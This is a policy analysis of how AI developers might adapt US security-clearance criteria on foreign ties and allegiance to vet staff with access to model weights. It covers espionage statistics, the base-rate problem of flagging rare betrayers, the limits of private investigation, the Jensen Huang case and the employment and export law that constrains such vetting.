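### What caught spies had in common

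The most direct evidence comes from a database of Americans caught spying, which a Pentagon research centre has kept since the 1980s. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) uses it to compare spies from different periods. Of those who began before 1990, 21 percent had shown allegiance to another country or cause, compared with 46 percent of the 37 who began between 1990 and 2007.

EASI Consult compared these figures with the results for 1,084 people the government had investigated for clearances. None of them had a significant issue under Guideline A.

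The two groups are not comparable, despite the striking contrast between them. Researchers studied the spies after they were exposed and could draw on press reports and court records, while the applicants had only been through an ordinary background investigation. Spying is itself a disqualifying condition under Guideline A, so any spy would have a Guideline A issue by the time of arrest. The figures also don't show whether the spies already had these allegiances when the government cleared them.

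A fairer test would match each spy with a cleared colleague of similar age and position who did not spy, and compare what investigators knew about both. The reviewers knew of only one study that did this, a 2003 dissertation, which covered drugs, debt, crime, alcohol and emotional problems. The paper on allegiance and foreign ties therefore had no such comparison to draw on, unlike a companion paper on financial problems, also released by ODNI.

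Later figures support the view that foreign attachments matter. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) found that, of 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 46 percent had foreign relatives and 58 percent had foreign business or professional contacts. Among the 1,084 people in the earlier sample, only 7.6 percent had an important issue under Guideline B, and 16.9 percent had any issue. Some of this gap is probably real, but the measures differ. Herbig's database would count a cousin in Toronto as a foreign relative, while an adjudicator might see no issue.

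Herbig also found that 30 of the 67 (45 percent, up from about a quarter in earlier periods) had acted at least partly from divided loyalties, which she defines as putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States. But 13 of the 30 were born in the United States, so a lab that looked only at immigrants would have missed them. Money was a more common motive than divided loyalties, playing a part in 37 of the 67 cases. And 29 of the 67 held no security clearance when they began, so the guidelines could not have stopped them.

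The fear of coercion, which decided Harvey's case, has the least support in the figures. Herbig found nobody who began spying after 1980 mainly for that reason. She notes that the Soviet bloc could once threaten relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and that foreign agents had blackmailed gay people when exposure could ruin them. Both kinds of pressure had largely disappeared by the 1990s.

Few of the spies caught in recent decades seem to have been coerced, but that may be because the government refused clearances to the people most open to threats, or because coerced spies are harder to catch. The database also covers only Americans, while a lab employs people whose own governments could threaten them directly. Still, DOHA's Appeal Board places a "very heavy burden" on applicants because of a kind of pressure that is rare in the known cases.

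Any test at hiring also misses later events that may lead someone to spy. In Herbig's 2008 report, 57 of 173 spies, or 33 percent, had been through a divorce, a death, a new relationship or some other upheaval in the six to eight months before they tried to spy. EASI Consult likewise says a critical event, often at work, seems to have set off about a third of cases. These figures also lack a comparison group, and many people who never spy go through a bereavement or a break-up in any given eight months.

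### Dual citizens and mixed loyalties

Dual citizenship was the only subject on which the reviewers found research linking the facts the guidelines consider to people's attachment to a country. Staton, Jackson and Canache analysed two surveys, each of more than 4,000 Latino immigrants who had become US citizens. Among those with only US citizenship, 73 percent identified as American and 86 percent had voted, compared with 60 percent and 73 percent of dual citizens. A Canadian study of census records for more than two million residents found differences in the same direction, but most were smaller.

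EASI Consult took survey findings as support for treating dual citizenship as a sign of weaker attachment. The findings are weak support, because most of the dual citizens in the American surveys still called themselves American. More than a quarter of them did not vote, but that isn't evidence of whether any of them would steal a secret. The 2017 guidelines instead gave a second citizenship less weight.

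Research on identity also casts doubt on the idea that a person has a fixed amount of loyalty to divide between countries. In a study of more than 5,000 immigrant teenagers in 13 countries, the correlation between attachment to their ethnic group and attachment to their new country ranged from -0.28 to 0.32, and was often close to zero. How strongly a teenager felt Vietnamese, for example, was usually a poor guide to how Canadian he felt. Some people blend two identities, while others switch from one to the other between home and work.

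The reviewers concluded that people can hold several attachments without feeling torn. They suggested that Guidelines B, C and L might therefore be most useful for spotting people whom someone else could force into a conflict between their attachments. However, the identity research they reviewed covers voluntary behaviour and provides little evidence about what people do under threat.

A person who feels no conflict can also be a risk, because he may be less likely than someone who feels torn to ask whether he is right. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave an Israeli contact access to roughly 150 documents between 1979 and 1985 and took no money. Herbig recounts that at his sentencing in 2009, Kadish said he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

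EASI Consult recommended finding out how people had handled such situations before, which a lab could easily do. If a researcher's former supervisor in Seoul once asked her for unpublished results, her answer to him is better evidence than how often she speaks Korean at home. But the reviewers also advised adjudicators to look for language and marriage within an ethnic group as signs of attachment. A company that followed that advice would be collecting evidence for a discrimination claim against itself. It would also learn very little, because the reviewers admitted that nobody knows how to compare the strength of one identity with another.

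### Two betrayers among 2,000 employees

Even a test that identified a good share of future betrayers would mostly flag innocent people, because betrayal is rare. Suppose two of a lab's 2,000 employees will one day betray it, and its test flags 46 percent of betrayers (the share of recent spies in the 2008 report who had another allegiance) and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, the test would flag about one betrayer and 20 innocent employees.

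On average, the test will flag about one of the two betrayers and 1 percent of the other 1,998 employees, or about 20 people. Under 5 percent of its flags are therefore correct, about one in 21, and the test doesn't show which one.

The result depends heavily on how often the test flags honest people:

| Honest employees flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 6 | 13 percent |
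| 1 percent | 20 | 4.4 percent |
| 5 percent | 100 | 0.9 percent |
| 7.6 percent | 152 | 0.6 percent |

The lowest rate is a rough upper limit based on the government's finding of no significant Guideline A issue among 1,084 people. When something never happens in a sample, a rough upper limit for its true rate is three divided by the sample size. The highest rate is that of important foreign-influence issues in the same sample. A lab that asked about foreign ties would probably do worse than the highest rate, because far more of its staff have them.

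The 46 percent figure is generous because it describes what researchers could learn about spies after they were exposed. A lab would have to see the same signs years earlier, in someone who might be hiding them or might not have developed them yet. If the test caught only 10 percent of future betrayers at hiring and still flagged 1 percent of everyone else, about 1 percent of the people it flagged would be future betrayers. It would also miss both betrayers about four times in five. Even at 46 percent, it would miss both 29 percent of the time, and a lab that trusted the test might then watch its unflagged staff less carefully.

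The number of betrayers is also a guess. If the 2,000 included one betrayer instead of two, the share of correct flags would fall by about half.

### What a weak test is still good for

Defenders of the guidelines can reply that a flag, like an airport scanner's alarm, can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. In the example with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a flag raises the chance that an employee is a betrayer from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23.

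Whether someone should lose access because of a flag depends on the stakes. For the leading researcher whose lab feared a $3 billion theft, the threshold was a 1 percent chance. If betrayal meant such a theft, a flag from the test with 1 percent false alarms would put her chance at 4.4 percent, well over the threshold, while a flag from the test with 5 percent false alarms would put it just under. The lab would therefore need to know its false-alarm rate before it could act sensibly on a flag, and it can't get that rate from the government's figures.

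The criteria might also deter people. Someone with a secret tie to a foreign government may decide not to apply for a job that involves questions about such ties. The finding of no serious allegiance issues among 1,084 people could reflect deterrence, but it could also mean that people with such issues were very rare or lied successfully.

Using flags to start an inquiry is easier to defend. Suppose a second check of the lab's 21 flagged employees clears 90 percent of the innocent ones and wrongly clears 20 percent of the betrayers. About two innocent people and, on average, 0.7 of a betrayer would remain flagged, so roughly one flag in four would be right. The second check has to use new evidence, such as records of which files the person has copied, because another manager's opinion of the same parents in Shanghai would add almost nothing.

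Research on identity suggests that discrimination strengthens people's attachment to their ethnic group and weakens their attachment to the country they live in. If something similar happens in companies, a lab that repeatedly questioned its Chinese employees because of their relatives could damage the loyalty it was trying to measure. The lab would do better to ask everyone with the same access the same questions.

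A flag does the least harm if it leads only to a limit on copying model weights, like the one suggested for the researcher with parents in China. But it would be simpler to apply that limit to everyone who can copy the weights. That would also cover any betrayer the test missed, and nobody would have to answer the security team's questions about their family.

### Employees who act for a cause

Nearly all this research concerns loyalty to countries. An employee of an AI developer may be more likely to break the rules because she thinks a model is dangerous, or that everyone should have it, than out of loyalty to another country. The espionage statistics are of limited help in judging that risk, because they group allegiance to another country with allegiance to a cause, and the causes include communism and terrorist movements.

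Leakers are a closer comparison, though Herbig's study includes only seven. One was Shamai Leibowitz, a lawyer with American and Israeli citizenship who worked for the FBI as a Hebrew linguist. In 2009 he gave a blogger about 200 pages of secret transcripts of conversations inside the Israeli embassy in Washington. He was uneasy about Israel's efforts to influence American opinion and feared that it would attack Iran, whereas an adjudicator worried about his second citizenship would have expected him to favour Israel. The test of foreign preference would have flagged him, but for the wrong reason. A security team watching for contact with Israeli officials would have missed the leak, because he gave the transcripts to a blogger.

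Others leaked for reasons that had little to do with their beliefs. Stephen Kim, an intelligence analyst who gave a television reporter secret information about North Korea, told the FBI that the reporter had exploited his vanity. The prosecutor said Kim had acted out of ego and a desire to advance his career. A lab that assumed every leaker was an activist would overlook people like him.

The reviewers suggested that people who think of themselves as citizens of the world would act in the interests of the United States as long as those interests agreed with their moral principles, and might become a greater risk when the two conflicted. This sounds a lot like an engineer who believes in her company's mission until it releases a model she considers unsafe. But the reviewers' suggestion is speculation drawn from theory, and they said that research on this kind of identity was scarce.

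Testing for beliefs would have the same statistical problem as testing for foreign ties. Suppose that 300 of the lab's 2,000 employees have signed a petition to pause AI development, and that both future betrayers are among them. A test that flagged every signatory would catch both, which is far better than any real test is likely to do. It would still be wrong about 298 of the 300 people it flagged, or more than 99 percent.

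The theory of planned behaviour suggests more useful questions than whether an employee wants a pause: whether she thinks it acceptable to sabotage a training run to get one, whether people she respects would approve, and whether she believes she could do it. In two of the studies of cheating, students who felt a moral obligation not to cheat were less likely to intend to, even after the researchers controlled for their other attitudes. An employee who wants a pause but feels bound to protect what the company has entrusted to her is probably a smaller risk than a colleague with no views on AI who feels no such duty. But a determined saboteur would lie about all this, and nobody has tried these questions on people who guard valuable secrets.

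The company can influence some of the answers. Research on trade unions found that workers could be loyal to both their union and their employer when the two cooperated, but felt they had to choose when the two were hostile. By analogy, a company that treats a campaign for AI safety as an enemy may force employees who support the campaign to take sides. If the company listens to their objections and sometimes acts on them, fewer employees should feel they have to choose, including some whom no test would have flagged.

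## Investigation: what the government can find out and a company cannot

A second check on a flagged employee helps only if it brings in new evidence, and the government can get far more evidence than a company can. When an engineer at a defence contractor applies for a clearance, investigators can compare her answers with police, credit and border records and with intelligence files. A lab that hires the same engineer can ask her the same questions but has far fewer records to check her answers against. However, the lab has a detailed record of what she does on its computers, which a background investigation rarely includes.

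### The questionnaire

Most of an investigation starts from the questionnaire. It lists names, addresses and dates to check, and the applicant signs releases that let schools, employers and others talk to investigators. A deliberate lie on the form can lead to five years in prison under the federal law on false statements.

The Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear work under *Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter or Special Nuclear Material*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. People must give "full, frank, and truthful answers" to relevant questions and, if asked, authorise others to supply information. If they refuse, the department may stop processing their application or withdraw a clearance they already have. They then have 30 days to appeal if they think the department misapplied these rules.

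A lab can copy much of this arrangement. It can require a signed questionnaire for access to model weights and give other work to people who won't complete it. But someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only dismissal. The lack of a criminal penalty may matter less for spies, who already risk longer sentences for espionage, than for ordinary applicants tempted to leave out something embarrassing.

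On April 22, 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) issued *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria*, which ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' employees with clearances. Investigators used to re-examine a clearance holder's life at intervals that depended on the level of the clearance. Now every holder, whatever the level, has to submit a new questionnaire every five years, and automated checks cover the time in between.

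According to DCSA, up-to-date answers make the automated checks much more effective and save investigators from having to track people down. So even an agency with access to official records depends on what people tell it. A lab has far fewer people to ask, so it could ask more often than every five years.

### Interviews and background reports

Investigators can also interview an applicant's colleagues, neighbours and former supervisors, including people she did not suggest. A company usually hears from referees the candidate has chosen, and former employers often confirm only her job title and dates for fear of being sued. A lab can pay a background-check company to find out more, but then it has to follow the laws on background reports.

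The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers background reports on criminal records as well as credit. An employer must tell the candidate in a separate document that it plans to get a report, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her based on the report, the employer must give her a copy so that she can correct mistakes. The head of a federal agency, unlike a company, can delay this step in a national security investigation if, for example, showing her the report would endanger someone.

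California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act goes further than federal law. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, the federal definition of an "investigative" report covers only information from interviews with people such as neighbours and associates, while California's covers information from any source about a person's character, reputation or way of life. Someone whose rights an employer violates can sue for her losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and may also get punitive damages and legal fees.

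According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the employer must name the agency preparing the report, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and tell the candidate that she can see the agency's file on her.

Some of what a clearance investigator would see never reaches the employer. In California, background-check agencies generally cannot report a conviction once seven years have passed since the judgment, release or parole, whereas the clearance questionnaire asks about some serious offences however long ago they happened. Seyfarth's 2023 edition notes an exception to California's limit for employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to check for certain records, but no regulator requires labs to run such checks on everyone who can copy model weights. A lab that looks up arrests or court cases itself must normally give the candidate the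 records under California law, unless she has waived that right.

California also limits employers' use of credit reports to certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. A US credit report can reveal unpaid debts, but it is unlikely to show a flat in Shanghai or a salary from a start-up in Beijing. It is therefore more useful for Guideline F, which covers finances, than for the foreign interests in Guideline B.

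### The complaint to the Senate

A lab might also want a specialist firm to check whether a candidate has hidden ties to a foreign government. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that California's law can prevent companies from running these checks because the candidate can ask for the report. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer and a co-founder of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Just Security quotes him as saying that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

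Suppose a firm discovers that a candidate's former professor recruits engineers for a foreign military laboratory, and that the two still write to each other. If the candidate is working for the professor, they will both learn from the report what the firm knows and perhaps how it found out. The laboratory can then send someone with a better cover story.

But the report may be wrong. A firm searching Chinese company registers for a common name will find many people, and the candidate may be the only one who can explain that an arms company director with the same name is someone else. The Uzbek-born engineer in Harvey's case corrected the government's mistake about $700,000 in foreign pensions because he had seen the allegation in writing. The California law's stated purpose, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, includes making sure that the information agencies pass on is accurate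 and relevant.

The law also allows some secrecy. Agencies need not reveal sources they used only to prepare the report, except public records and commercial databases, unless the matter goes to court (Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009)). Under another section in FindLaw, the rules on telling the candidate and giving her a copy do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects her of misconduct. The complaint therefore mostly concerns routine checks on people nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

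Complete secrecy is hard to justify for those people. Even the government gives applicants a written statement of reasons when it refuses them, though it can leave out classified details. A sensible change to the law might let a firm hide more about its methods but require the employer to tell a candidate which facts it is holding against her.

### Polygraphs

The Energy Department requires polygraph tests for certain jobs, and people who refuse may lose their access.

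The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test, but it does not apply to the government as an employer. A company can still ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, if she had access to the property and the company can explain in writing why it suspects her. She can refuse, and the company cannot dismiss her because of the test result alone.

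OpenAI might therefore have been able to ask for a polygraph test after it found the recorder behind the television, but it could not have tested every engineer with access to model weights to see who had a foreign patron. Labs may not be losing much, since even SEAD 4 does not let an agency refuse a clearance solely because of an examiner's technical reading. Much of a polygraph's value probably comes from what nervous people admit before or during the test, and a company can get some of those admissions from a careful interview.

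### Travel, contacts and continuous vetting

The government can check the foreign trips that clearance holders report against border records. Continuous vetting uses automated checks to look for arrests, debts, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel and links to terrorism. Security staff can learn of an arrest soon after it happens, without waiting for the next questionnaire.

The monitoring has gaps. DCSA acknowledges that agencies have no established system for recognising each other's enrolments, so if it cannot confirm that another agency is monitoring someone, it asks for a new questionnaire. A more basic problem is that automated checks find only what someone has recorded, so they can detect a bankruptcy but not a conversation with a recruiter.

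When the Energy Department suspends a person's clearance, it must immediately notify her employer and any other agency where it knows she holds a clearance. An AI lab has no comparable way to warn an engineer's next employer. If it cuts off her access and she leaves for a rival, the rival may never learn why, partly because companies fear defamation suits.

A lab can ask employees to report trips and contacts, but it cannot check border records. It can buy a service that monitors arrests and lawsuits, although California's consent rules make that awkward. According to findings in a 2019 California bill (LegiPlex, 2019), federal law lets an employer get consent once for a person's whole employment, but California's law differs. Cautious employers there therefore ask again before each new report.

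The lab can see much more on its own computers, such as an unexpected login from abroad, a large download at night or an engineer opening files unrelated to her project. Just Security recommends that labs also log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses, because a model can produce sensitive information that is not in any stored file. The court filing about Alfozan's searches for executives' travel plans suggests that OpenAI had some record of how he used its internal AI tool.

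Logs have limits too. Google took more than a year to notice the files that Ding had disguised, and no log would show what an employee tells someone in person from memory.

### What intelligence files add

Disqualifying condition (d) of Guideline B is counterintelligence information, which may be classified, indicating that a person's access may pose an unacceptable risk. A company cannot establish this condition because it has no right to see the files that contain the evidence.

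Suppose a researcher reports that a consultant she met at a conference in Singapore has offered her $5,000 for a talk about training methods. The lab can look up the consultant's company and ask the researcher what he wanted. An intelligence agency may already know that he works for a foreign security service, or that he made the same offer to engineers at two other companies. Her report would therefore be much more useful to the agency than to the lab.

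### Nvidia's decision on Jensen Huang

The board of a chipmaker that supplies most AI developers could face this problem. Suppose its chief executive resigns after reports of extramarital affairs, and US officials suspect that one of the women has links to a foreign intelligence service. She is a foreign national and an executive at a data-centre company that buys the chipmaker's products.

Jensen Huang denies that she was an agent. He told senators that he met her at a dinner for customers in late 2023 and that their sexual relationship lasted from late 2024 until early 2026, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026). He had earlier told House committee leaders in a statement that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing*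 (2026). Committee Republicans, citing his interview, stressed that she had at least once had unmonitored access in China to a phone and a computer of his that held confidential Nvidia information, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

The government had a chance to learn about the relationship. Huang had held an Energy Department clearance since 2019 for Nvidia's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times and NBC News. He did not mention Alice Huang on his clearance form, and he testified that his lawyers had told him he did not have to.

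Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* that holders of a Q-level clearance need new approval every five years. A relationship that lasts little more than a year can begin and end between two questionnaires, and it leaves no trace in police or credit records. Unless the holder reports it, the government may have to learn of it from an informant or an intelligence operation.

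On November 17 Nvidia's chairman told investors the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board unanimously reinstated him. Nvidia said the board was confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed "no national security risk".

Mollman noted in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company did not identify the officials or explain the basis for their assessment. President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, and the news site Semafor reported that he had phoned in to a board meeting to argue for it. According to Orton, Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in reinstating him. CBS News reported that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, did not say whether investigators had interviewed Huang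 or examined the relationship.

Doubt counts against an applicant for a clearance, so a lack of evidence of a crime would not be enough to get one. On December 4 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that Huang was "quite unlikely" to get another clearance, but added that not all the facts were known. Wright also said that the department had revoked Huang's clearance when he left Nvidia because it went with the job, so the revocation was not a finding against him. Still, the board had accepted an assurance about Huang, whom the Energy Department did not expect to clear again.

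The files may be inconclusive. According to Inquisitr, the New York Times reported that US intelligence believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in the matter, reported that, in the FBI's assessment, the intelligence did not show she was a Chinese officer or asset. It also reported that Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Directors who saw all the files might still have been unsure, but they would have known how strong the evidence was and whether the officials reassuring them had described it fairly.

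The government's files were not much help to Nvidia before the scandal either. Huang says officials never warned him that she might have ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*). Whether agencies will share more with AI developers may depend on National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a June 2026 order that includes help with personnel vetting.

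The board could investigate a good deal without the files. It had already set up a committee of independent directors with its own lawyers, who could question Huang, examine company devices and review the sales to Megaspeed. Huang has acknowledged that he did not tell Nvidia about the affair until he resigned. An undisclosed relationship with a customer's executive is a serious conflict of interest whether or not she was a spy, and the board could judge that part of the case itself.

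### Which conditions a company could establish

Under each of Guidelines A, B and C, a company can establish some disqualifying conditions from its own systems, public records and what employees tell it. To establish others, it would need information that only a government is likely to have.

| Condition | What a company could establish | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A: sabotage or espionage | Theft or tampering on its own systems; public criminal cases | Secret acts elsewhere |
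| A: association or sympathy with people who use force or break the law for political ends | Public posts and open membership | Private ties |
| B: risky foreign relatives and contacts | Those the employee reports | Those she leaves out; a relative's secret work for a security service |
| B: foreign property and business interests | Those she reports; companies in public registers | Undeclared bank accounts; shares in someone else's name |
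| B: contact with foreign intelligence | Approaches that she reports or that appear on company systems | Who is really behind an approach |
| B: counterintelligence information about her | Nothing | All of it |
| C: work for a foreign government or military | Jobs that she reports or that are public | Secret work |
| C: undeclared foreign passports, or failure to use a US passport at the border | Little beyond her own answers | Passport and border records |

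Some of these entries describe information that a company could find but should not necessarily look for. Searching employees' posts for political sympathies would repeat the mistakes of the loyalty boards, and discrimination law limits questions about relatives and citizenship.

Mitigating conditions are easier for a company to establish, because the employee wants to provide the evidence. She can show that she resigned from a foreign company's board, sold a property or reported an approach on the day it happened. But if her parents live in China, the most important mitigating claim is that nobody is likely to put pressure on them. She cannot prove this, and a lab has no files that would help her.

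## What employment and export law allow a company to do

The law may bar a company from acting on a fact it has established about an employee. Harvey could lawfully refuse an engineer a clearance because his parents lived in China. If a lab took the same engineer off a project for that reason, he could sue it for discrimination and might well win, because employment law lets employers follow the government's security requirements but gives them very little freedom to impose their own. Export law, by contrast, sometimes requires a company to keep technology from its foreign employees. In June 2026, an export order forced a leading lab to do so the same day.

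### National origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. The law bars employers from refusing to hire people, dismissing them or treating them worse in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*).

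Permission to work with model weights is probably one of those privileges, since a researcher without it may miss the best projects. The Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). A police sergeant had kept her rank and pay but lost her place in an intelligence unit, and the Court held that she had to show only "some harm", not serious harm.

Of the three guidelines, Guideline B is the most open to challenge under Title VII because it covers foreign relatives. EEOC regulations also forbid discriminating against people for marrying or associating with people of a particular national origin. A lab could argue that it is concerned with where an engineer's parents live now, not where the family comes from. But most people with parents in China were born there, so the rule would mainly affect people of Chinese origin.

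Title VII can prohibit such a rule even if the lab did not mean to discriminate. The lab would have to show that the rule was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the engineer could win by showing that the lab refused to adopt another practice that would serve the same purpose with less effect on his group. Requiring a colleague's approval before anyone copies the weights could be one such practice. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

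A lab that discriminates on purpose cannot use business necessity as a defence. If it refused access to everyone born in China, it could not justify this by citing Chinese espionage, however good its evidence. National origin does not have to be the only reason, because a lab breaks the law if national origin was "a motivating factor". Title VII lets an employer hire by national origin where the business cannot normally operate otherwise, but a lab would struggle to show that only people born elsewhere can train its models.

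### The exception for government security programmes

Section 703(g) of Title VII allows a contractor to drop an engineer from a classified project when the government refuses him a clearance. An employer may dismiss or refuse to hire someone who fails a national security requirement for the position or the premises, provided the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or a presidential executive order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of title VII protection* (2014) restates the exception in the EEOC's rules.

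The contractor does not have to prove that the engineer's parents-in-law are a danger, and under *Egan* a court will not require the government to prove it. The criterion is therefore almost impossible to challenge when an agency uses it. A lab that copied SEAD 4 into its staff handbook would not have this protection, because no statute or order requires it to vet the people who handle its weights. If the lab also did classified work for the Pentagon, the exception would cover only the positions involved in that work.

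Section 703(g) refers only to hiring, dismissal and referral for a job, so it does not clearly cover an employer that keeps someone on but withholds one permission. A court would probably not penalise a contractor for taking a milder step than those the law allows, but the wording suits labs poorly, because they will often want to limit access without dismissing anyone.

Title VII does not apply to foreigners working outside the United States. The Canadian researcher in a London office would have to rely on Britain's Equality Act 2010, which treats nationality as part of race. That law permits proportionate action to safeguard national security, even if the government has not required it. A lab might therefore find it easier to defend a restriction on security grounds in London than in San Francisco, though it would have to persuade a tribunal that the restriction was proportionate.

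Federal officials have turned their attention to discrimination against American workers. As Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* describes, the EEOC issued a fact sheet on the subject in November 2025. It also removed a passage on citizenship discrimination from its website. The agency may now be less willing to take up the case of a Chinese-born engineer, but the statute has not changed and she can still sue with her own lawyer.

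### Citizenship

Title VII does not directly prohibit discrimination by citizenship. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could refuse to hire a Mexican citizen because she was not a US citizen, as long as it was not using citizenship as a cover for discrimination by national origin.

Congress partly closed this gap in 1986 with a section of immigration law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020). Employers with more than three employees may not use citizenship status as a reason to refuse to hire or to dismiss a "protected individual". The term covers:

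- US citizens and nationals
- most permanent residents, until they have been eligible for citizenship for six months without applying
- refugees and people granted asylum

The list does not include people on work visas, so this part of the law does not protect the South Korean researcher in California. It probably did protect Abdulrahman Alfozan when OpenAI hired him in 2025, because he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and later had a citizenship interview scheduled. OpenAI would have risked breaking the law if it had turned him away for being Saudi or for not yet being a US citizen.

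An employer may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen when hiring. This second exception is of little use to a lab choosing among researchers with very different skills.

This law mainly affects Guideline C and the usual rule that only citizens can get clearances. It covers hiring and firing but not access, so a lab that hired a permanent resident and then denied her access to the model weights because she wasn't a citizen would probably not break it. She might have a claim under section 1981, a civil rights law from the 1860s that covers the terms of a contract as well as the decision to offer one. The federal appeals court for California applied section 1981 to citizenship in a 2024 case about hiring at Meta, but other courts have disagreed about how far it protects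 foreigners from private employers.

### Political opinion

Guideline A covers association and sympathy, so it involves a different set of laws. Title VII does not protect political opinion, and it still contains a 1964 clause that denies its protection to members of the Communist Party of the United States. The First Amendment does not restrict private employers.

In California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, Section 1101 of the Labor Code prohibits any employer rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that controls or tends to control their political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 prohibits employers from using the threat of dismissal to influence those activities. Breaking either section is a crime, and an employee can also sue for damages.

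In a 1979 case about gay employees at a telephone company, the California Supreme Court read these sections broadly, holding that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a party or candidate. The sections therefore probably protect both the hypothetical employee who signs a petition to pause AI development and the one who campaigns for companies to release their weights. A lab policy of vetting staff for sympathy with either cause could violate section 1101.

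Neither section protects politically motivated theft or sabotage. The employee who called a thief a hero is a harder case, because he could say he was making a political point about corporate secrecy. A refusal based only on the post would look like punishment for an opinion, so the lab also has a legal reason to ask him first whether he would do the same.

New York protects political campaigning and fundraising outside working hours, except for activity that creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets. Many states have no comparable law for private employees. A lab with offices in several states could follow the Californian rule everywhere, so that it would not have to justify treating an engineer's petition differently in Texas than in San Francisco.

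### When showing someone a file is an export

Employment law mostly requires a lab to ignore nationality, but export law sometimes requires it to ask. The main export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Letting a foreign colleague read a file or explaining it in a meeting can count as a release.

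Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under these rules. A permanent resident with parents in Beijing can therefore see everything her American colleagues see, while a Canadian on a work visa may need a licence. Under Guideline B, the permanent resident would probably be the greater concern. A lab could therefore comply fully with export law without reducing the risk that someone will threaten an employee's parents.

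According to Just Security, each licence application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Companies can release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the ITAR, the stricter rules for arms exports, the government's policy is to refuse licences for them.

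Past citizenship can also matter. An engineer on a work visa who used to be a Chinese citizen and is now a Canadian one counts as Canadian under the EAR, which are based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR also include past citizenships, so for arms data the engineer still counts as Chinese as well as Canadian.

AI models complicate export controls because they can produce controlled information on request. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive an answer that counts as controlled technical data, even if nobody at the lab had that information before. Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of these tests but, in most cases, still allowing them access to the model.

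### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order required it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers that day because, according to Just Security, it could not screen users by nationality.

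Anthropic understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The reason did not concern any employee. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It complied but called the order a misunderstanding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so foreign staff lost access without learning why the government required it.

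The public accounts do not make it entirely clear whom the order covered. Anthropic wrote "any foreign national", which in ordinary usage includes permanent residents. Just Security describes a licence requirement for "foreign persons", a term that does not cover permanent residents. A company with one evening to decide would have a strong incentive to choose the broader reading, even though it might exclude people whom export law treats like citizens.

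The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after more than two weeks of negotiation. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

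While the order was in force, a lab that kept foreign persons away from the models was complying with a legal requirement. After the order ended, the same exclusion would have been the lab's own policy, which it would have had to defend under employment law like any other company policy.

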